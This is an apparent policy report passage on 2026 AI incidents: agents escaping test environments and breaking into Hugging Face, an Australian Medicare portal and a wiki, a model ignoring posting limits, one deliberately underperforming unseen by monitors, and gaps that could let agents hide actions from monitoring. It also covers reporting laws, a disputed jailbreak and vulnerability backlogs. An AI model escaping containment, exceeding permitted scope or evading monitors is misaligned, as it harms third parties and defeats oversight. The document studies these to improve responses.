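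On 11 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the evaluation runs that day. On 20 July staff connected the activity to the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

If first evidence dates from 26 May, the warning window was 46 days. OpenAI began to stop the responsible runs after 54 days, at least 8 days too late. Someone who knew only about the alert of 19 July would conclude that there had been no warning, but somebody had noticed within about five days of the first evidence. The delay came afterwards, because either the observation didn't reach the people who could have acted on it or they didn't see what it meant.

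OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring using what it knew about how these agents had behaved. The next agents might do something the monitors haven't been trained to recognise.

The two-week training pause followed in late July, and the largest run restarted 39 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. For future incidents, OpenAI gave its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that a monitoring alert of the highest severity is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

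In the next escape, on 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to 吴's report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the rule's limit, because an automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported the shutdown failure.

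Detection time has fallen from weeks to 15 minutes, so stopping the model, which takes two and a half hours, is now the slow part. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier model that needed only an hour to find a way out of its test environment.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company would restart only after confirming the repair and carrying out further attacks on its own defences. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the restricted environments and found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted 6 to 11 days, depending on when it began.

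Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If it did, the 15-minute figure applies only to the incident that the monitoring detected.

After two incidents it reported in late July, Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by AISI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's new monitoring, which automatically blocks a suspected escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's procedure gives people up to half an hour to decide first. Blocking immediately will interrupt more harmless work, but it seems the better default with agents this fast.

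Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but called for predictable and verifiable rules instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also called for preventive controls that still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's agent escaped again less than three weeks later.

### Harm that needs no release

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the July break-in, so no test scheduled for just before release could have prevented it.

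OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the greatest risks. The evaluations in which the agents escaped had no such monitoring. They also ran without the safeguards that paying customers' models have, because their purpose was to measure what the models could do. A model's full ability is easiest to see with the safeguards off, which is also when it can do the most damage. Transformer points out that AI companies run models without guardrails internally, and the same is presumably true wherever someone measures dangerous capabilities properly.

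Even when a company plans a release, the final version it tests may not be the most dangerous one. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, once staff were using the model. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final one as greatly improved. A test in April would have fairly represented the model that partners received, but would have understated the danger of what Anthropic had been running internally in the weeks before.

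A short review has little chance of catching rare behaviour. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a review of 1,000 tasks has a 10% chance of catching it. If staff then give the model 50,000 tasks, the model will probably do it about five times.

Larger tests help with this. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its alignment results. Astra's written reasoning is also less revealing than its predecessor's. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

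The alternative is to start with limited internal use, watch closely, and stop when something goes wrong. OpenAI did this in the first half of 2026 with the model that later got out of its test environment in an hour. The model had been told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it published them on a public website instead. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole sessions, and restored limited access a few weeks before July 20. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

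This is a sensible way to learn, but it relies on the first failure being small. Here the damage was minor, although it couldn't be undone because other people had already seen the published method and used it in their own work. With a model at Astra's level, the first failure could be a break-in at another company. The strongest controls therefore have to be in place when internal use begins, which is when the company knows least about the model.

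### What outside assessors can see

Company tests can also miss things that outsiders find. OpenAI gave Astra the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. AISI, however, found that Astra went beyond its permitted scope in a minority of cases, even when the instructions stated the limits explicitly. Some of those actions were simulated attacks on the software supply chain, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

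AISI's findings were about one model shortly before its release. To learn about internal use, outsiders need earlier and continuing access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', which is much more than METR had for its October review. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

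OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Four groups of specialists may notice more than one would. But each works within an agreed scope, which might easily leave out activity like the evaluations that led to the July break-in, which OpenAI hadn't thought to monitor. The four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A month's delay would matter little for a study of general practices, but it would use up a fifth of the time for a warning about a capability that others will have within five months.

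Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic still decides whether to pause or release a model.

Companies also need outsiders at the end of the process, to check that a repair works. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

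## How long governments take to learn of a danger and act

A government often learns that a model is dangerous from the company that trained it. In the best-documented case of 2026, the news took three months to reach the country's leaders. Once a government knows, an emergency order can stop a closed model within a day, while a new law takes a year or more.

### Reporting deadlines

Three laws set deadlines for telling a government about a serious AI incident. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the safety chapter of its voluntary code of practice, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio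 and colleagues, 2025), covers incident reporting.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
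| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | In force | The developer becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, it can also run from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds suspicious logs on 1 March and the company finishes its investigation on 21 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 21 March, making its report due on 5 April. In New York, the report would be due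 on 4 March if the logs alone were convincing enough.

The European deadlines also apply before a developer is certain. If it reasonably suspects that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, it must report this within two days of becoming aware, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI organisation. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to the law firm BCLP. The duty took effect before it could be enforced. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules for new models only from August 2026 and has to wait until August 2027 for older ones, as Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

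A bigger weakness of the American laws is that most of the AI incidents of 2026 probably would not have triggered the reporting deadlines. Both states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The only case that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to report it, unless the agents' behaviour counted as this kind of deception.

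Under these rules, governments mainly learn about damage, while evidence that a model could do damage reaches them by other routes. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. These are due every three months by default, so a worrying assessment reaches the state after about six weeks on average and three months at worst. If the warning window is five months, the worst case leaves two months for everything else. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and signatories of the EU's code give the AI Office a safety report before a model goes on the market. Neither requirement helps much with a model that stays inside the company.

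Few people see the reports. California and New York both exempt them from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may see versions with trade secrets redacted. California will start producing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, and New York in 2028. A hospital or bank that needs to repair its systems therefore learns nothing from these reports unless officials pass on a warning.

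### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

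OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived.

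The delay totalled 92 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The government then took 9 days to pass the news upwards.

A reporting law could have shortened only the 29 days in the middle. If all three laws had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report by 27 August under SB 53, 17 August under the EU's five-day limit, and 15 August under the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act deadline would have saved 26 days, but Australia would still have waited 57 days to be notified, even if it had received the report that day. None of the laws would have required OpenAI to send Australia the report, since each law requires reports to go to its own jurisdiction's authorities. SB 53 lets Californian officials forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but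 it doesn't mention foreign governments.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, although it had read parts of internal program files and created a test file on the server. The delay still mattered because, for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a hole in the portal that an AI agent could find without a password, and the people who could close it did not. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. A named contact on each side would also have shortened the government's own nine-day delay at almost no cost.

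Other incidents were also disclosed late. OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). In early September the company promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting attacks by escaped agents (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). By 16 October, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. If a case from the end of June was first published in mid-October, the public learned of it three and a half months after it happened.

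Part of this backlog exists because OpenAI couldn't report what it hadn't yet found in its records. But it could clearly have reported the Medicare case faster. That took at least 29 days, whereas OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after its staff made the connection.

### Eleven weeks to a joint warning

Anthropic gave the US administration early access to Claude Mythos Preview and warned of its implications for computer security before announcing the model publicly on 7 April. Other governments could learn of the danger from the announcement, so the delay after that date was in responding to it.

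| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 12 June | US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both models for everyone | 66 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights | 70 |
| 23 June | Press reports a joint warning from the Five Eyes | 77 |
| 26 June | Anthropic partly restores access | 80 |
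| About 1 July | US government lifts the order | 85 |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a bill on shutting down AI systems | 107 |
| End of August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | About 146 |

The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the best AI models would soon transform both attack and defence in computer security. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a statement quoted in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026). They expected models capable of serious harm to be publicly available within that time.

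That was a good forecast, as the weights of GLM-5.3 were available about ten weeks later. But the warning came 77 days into the 146 between the Mythos announcement and that point, so an organisation that started work because of it had less than half of the time left. A lack of evidence can't have been the main reason for the delay, since AISI, part of one of the five governments, had tested Mythos Preview in April. Eleven weeks is a long time to spend on a statement that doesn't fix anything by itself, even if five countries need time to agree on a text, though individual agencies may have given their own industries earlier notice.

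### The export-control order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department, which cited urgent security concerns. Anthropic couldn't easily restrict users by nationality, so it began disabling both models for all customers that evening. The government lifted the order around 1 July, about 19 days later.

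A government can therefore stop a closed model within hours of deciding to. The evidence behind this decision was much less impressive.

The warning apparently came from Amazon, whose researchers had used prompts to get information about security flaws out of Anthropic's model, according to Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to Spokes Wiki's collection of reports about the episode, *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the export-control order. The nearest thing to an official explanation came from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his council of science advisers. He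 said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that enabled harmful uses, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix it.

Anthropic described the episode very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the alleged jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find without any bypass. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.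 It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

No agency has publicly said that it checked the Amazon finding before the government acted on it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the research afterwards and concluded that it showed the kind of prompting defenders need, not a jailbreak. Her opinion carries some weight, although she got the paper from Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer. Critics observed that the government's technical agencies seemed to be absent, and the day after the order Just Security ran an essay by Justin Hendrix about "Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook". Their apparent absence is odd because, by Anthropic's account, the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards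 in the weeks before its launch. An agency may have verified the finding in secret, but the public would have no way of knowing how well.

On the public evidence the order looks like a mistake, though acting before being certain is sometimes right. OpenAI did so in August when it restricted its work on Astra. If an order costs c for every day it lasts when the alarm is false, and holding back costs l for every day when the danger is real, then acting before verification is better when the probability p of a real danger is high enough:

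p > c / (c + l).

The verification time v cancels out, so slow verification is no reason to wait. However, the harm from whichever error the government makes grows in proportion to v. If the June order responded to a false alarm, lifting it after 3 days instead of 19 would have avoided 84% of the harm.

The government's case is probably weakest on l, the harm that acting would prevent. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, as Anthropic claimed, then switching off Fable 5 prevented very little. But c was high, since Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, some of them defenders. If c is ten times l, the government should be at least 91% sure before acting. OpenAI's situation in August differed in both respects, because Astra's ability was new and the pause affected a model that no customer was using yet.

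The government can point out that Anthropic was judging its own product and had said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. When a large technology company tells an official that the safeguards have failed, the official can't simply take the developer's word that they haven't. This is a strong argument for having a technical agency on call, but a weaker one for a 19-day shutdown, because the disputed claim was narrow enough to test quickly. Anthropic compared the reported technique with what other models could do and published its conclusion on the day the order arrived.

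The order may also delay the next warning. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government and might keep more models in-house. Anthropic had been open about Mythos and, in Murphy's view, got little goodwill for it. Companies that agree will probably report little more than the law requires, and the law does not currently require them to report most of the useful early evidence.

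### How long a government assessment takes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI models, was the obvious agency to ask in June. Its work on GLM-5.2 gives an idea of how long a full assessment takes. Z.ai released that model on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. However, the assessment quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the published version was finished at least 31 days after the release.

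CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it didn't depend on Z.ai for access. But anyone else could download them too, so if testing took a month, defenders would learn of the model's capabilities a month after they became available.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. The model usually refused openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on real software flaws without any malicious framing.

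CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed the strongest closed models was reassuring for people planning defences, but only briefly. By the end of August, about six weeks after the earliest date CAISI could have published that finding, GLM-5.3 was available with more than twice GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. CAISI's description of GLM-5.2 was still accurate, but it was no longer a good guide to what an attacker could download.

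A month is a reasonable time for a broad assessment. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, science and ordinary programming, and checked its own setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's results. An emergency calls for a narrower assessment. A team that only had to test whether one technique unlocks one ability in Fable 5, and whether GPT-5.5 has the same ability without the technique, could probably finish in days.

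### New laws

A new law takes even longer. California legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 359 days after its introduction. That is quick for a law, but about two and a half times as long as the period from the Mythos announcement to the open release of GLM-5.3. The process took 23 months if counted from February 2024, when legislators introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September.

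New York's RAISE Act will have taken about 22 months to go from introduction to taking effect. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 51 months before its rules for general-purpose models took effect and 63 months before the AI Office could enforce them for new models.

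Legislators sometimes begin work before a danger appears, so it would be unfair to treat these figures simply as response times. SB 53 was in force three months before the Mythos announcement because legislators had started long before anybody had a model like that. A law's slow passage does the most damage when legislators wait for clear evidence before they begin. But if they start early, they have to guess what the danger will look like. The legislators behind SB 53 evidently had mass casualties and billion-dollar losses in mind. The incidents in 2026 were instead a series of smaller break-ins, most of which the law's reporting deadline does not cover.

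US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

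At the end of November, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, 130 days after its introduction. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if the president signed the bill on 31 December, the department would have 90 days to write the rules, making them due on 31 March 2027, more than eight months after the disclosure that prompted the bill.

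Those rules still wouldn't cover a repeat of the July break-in. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The July break-in began in an internal evaluation and mostly involved an unreleased model. The bill would also exclude Z.ai, because it covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. By CAISI's figures, Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Even if the bill covered Z.ai, a shutdown order couldn't affect copies of GLM-5.3 on private machines.

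In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop two AI models in an evening, so it isn't obvious that it lacked the power to do so. The bill would add a clearer legal basis and could reach American users directly, whereas an order about foreign nationals affects them only as a side effect. Under the bill, a company that defied an emergency order would also face fines of up to $20 million a day. But a shutdown power doesn't supply the technical judgement that seemed to be missing in June. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who should give such an order, what it should switch off and when it would be justified. Unless Congress answers those questions beforehand, officials will have to settle them during an emergency, which would delay the response.

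A second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do more to shorten the first delay. As introduced, it would require a report within 72 hours when a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover incidents like those of May and June. Its progress depends partly on a separate dispute over whether federal rules should replace state ones. The original text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep stronger protections, but no matching bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the Medicare breach.

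International agreement was at an earlier stage. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. If both efforts keep to their timetables, governments will have agreed on principles by late 2027 and will then need time to put them into practice. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the lag that AISI measured in mid-2026, models with the hacking abilities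 of the best closed models of November 2026 will be available to download by mid-2027.

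## How long it takes to repair software once AI can attack it

Software companies can repair their products without waiting for a new law. The seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 are the best-measured example of implementation, the last stage of a response. AI made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to check most of the flaws and write and install the fixes.

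### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting defenders use Mythos Preview first, began with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The first finds Anthropic described included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also included a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The people who maintain both programs had already fixed the flaws.

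Besides the $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The credits can pay for writing fixes as well as finding flaws, but the people who check and repair the code soon turned out to be the scarce resource. In hindsight, they should probably have received a larger share of the money.

Partners initially had to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic dropped this requirement after critics said it could leave smaller organisations exposed. Partners may now share what they find if they follow responsible disclosure practices.

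On 2 June, 56 days after the announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but the weights of GLM-5.3 were available in three. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them. That comparison understates the programme's reach, because one supplier's repair can protect millions of customers, though only after they install it.

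### From a suspected flaw to a fix

Finding and repairing a flaw takes six steps. A model finds a possible flaw, a person reproduces it, somebody reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers write a fix, they release it in a new version, and users install that version. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published figures for most of these steps. The table shows the figures as of 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the announcement.

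| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of every severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, fixed | 75 |

Of the candidates checked, 91% were real flaws, but the model often overrated their danger. The biggest drop-offs came at the steps that need people. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and after six weeks they had got through little more than a quarter of the candidates the model had rated serious. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

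Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The dashboard on which Anthropic tracks its reports gave a separate count for flaws of every severity, showing that maintainers had received 1,596 reports in 281 projects and fixed 97 flaws, or 6%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) repeated that count on a security mailing list the next day. It would be misleading to compare the 75 fixes with the 23,019 candidates, which gives 0.3%, because nobody had yet checked most of the candidates, let alone asked a maintainer to fix them.

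Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and they were also receiving many poor bug reports written with AI. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but this figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the slow ones. If repair times really averaged two weeks and followed an exponential distribution, and Anthropic had sent its 530 reports evenly over the four weeks before 22 May, about 57% of the flaws would have had a fix by that date. The actual share was 14%, so the true average must be much longer, unless most of the reports were only a few days old.

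### The 90-day custom

By custom, whoever finds a software flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix comes out if the maintainers finish one sooner. This gives maintainers time to write the fix and users time to install it. It works well if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

A downloadable model with strong hacking ability weakens that assumption. A maintainer who received a report on 3 June could still have been within the 90 days when GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic has therefore shortened its deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if maintainers are making progress. The target is 7 days if attackers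 are already using the flaw.

A shorter disclosure deadline puts useful pressure on a company that has been ignoring a report. It helps much less when the maintainer is a volunteer with 40 reports waiting, and publishing an unfixed flaw also helps attackers. Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. That is considerate, but a slower pace leaves more of the flaws Anthropic knows about unreported, so maintainers can't fix them.

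### The backlog in November

On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) has since published figures up to 2 November, again for flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The number of unfixed flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, even though the share of flaws with a fix doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and fixed about 3 flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four more years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

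Maintainers won't have to fix everything reported to them. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, sometimes at their request, and some of these will be false alarms. Maintainers will also decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. But the backlog excludes many flaws that outside firms have confirmed and nobody has reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and only 1,862 of the reports had gone through them. Duplicates and known bugs account for part of the difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

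More helpers would shorten the queue. On 25 June, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The launch came 79 days after the Mythos announcement, more than halfway through the time defenders had before GLM-5.3.

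### Doubts about the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was unimpressed by the May figures. He called Glasswing a fantastic PR move, noted that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and found "something fishy about the data". His main objection was that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could have used them. It does publish a hash (a short code computed from the full description) of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When the description comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. The hashes don't let outsiders check the thousands of candidates that never reach the public list. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws,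 but his short post gave no evidence for this.

About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck published a more detailed criticism, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger of individual findings. According to the dashboard, maintainers had fixed 421 flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's separate list of CVEs, the standard public identifiers for software flaws, had 70 entries, while the main ledger included 82 CVEs. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and hadn't reviewed it enough.

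Anthropic seems not to have answered Garrity directly, though some of its later explanations are relevant. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lists an identifier only after the period of secrecy has ended and the issuing authority has published the record. That could explain why many advisories counted on the dashboard were missing from the lists, but not why two lists of CVEs had different lengths. In November Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent to maintainers, after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings. The sceptics were therefore right that the published numbers needed checking.

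Garrity also found that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. In May Anthropic estimated that its scans had probably already found nearly 3,900 truly serious flaws. About 5,600 of the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical were probably valid. If maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of those, the estimate would fall to roughly 2,900. This correction is rough because maintainers have rated only a small and possibly unusual selection of flaws, but nearly 3,000 serious flaws would still be far more than volunteers can fix quickly.

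The maintainers already had fixes for 18 findings before Anthropic reported them. Garrity expects such duplication to increase as unreported findings get older. If other researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers probably can find them too, which makes it more dangerous to wait a long time before reporting them.

### Companies that repair their own code

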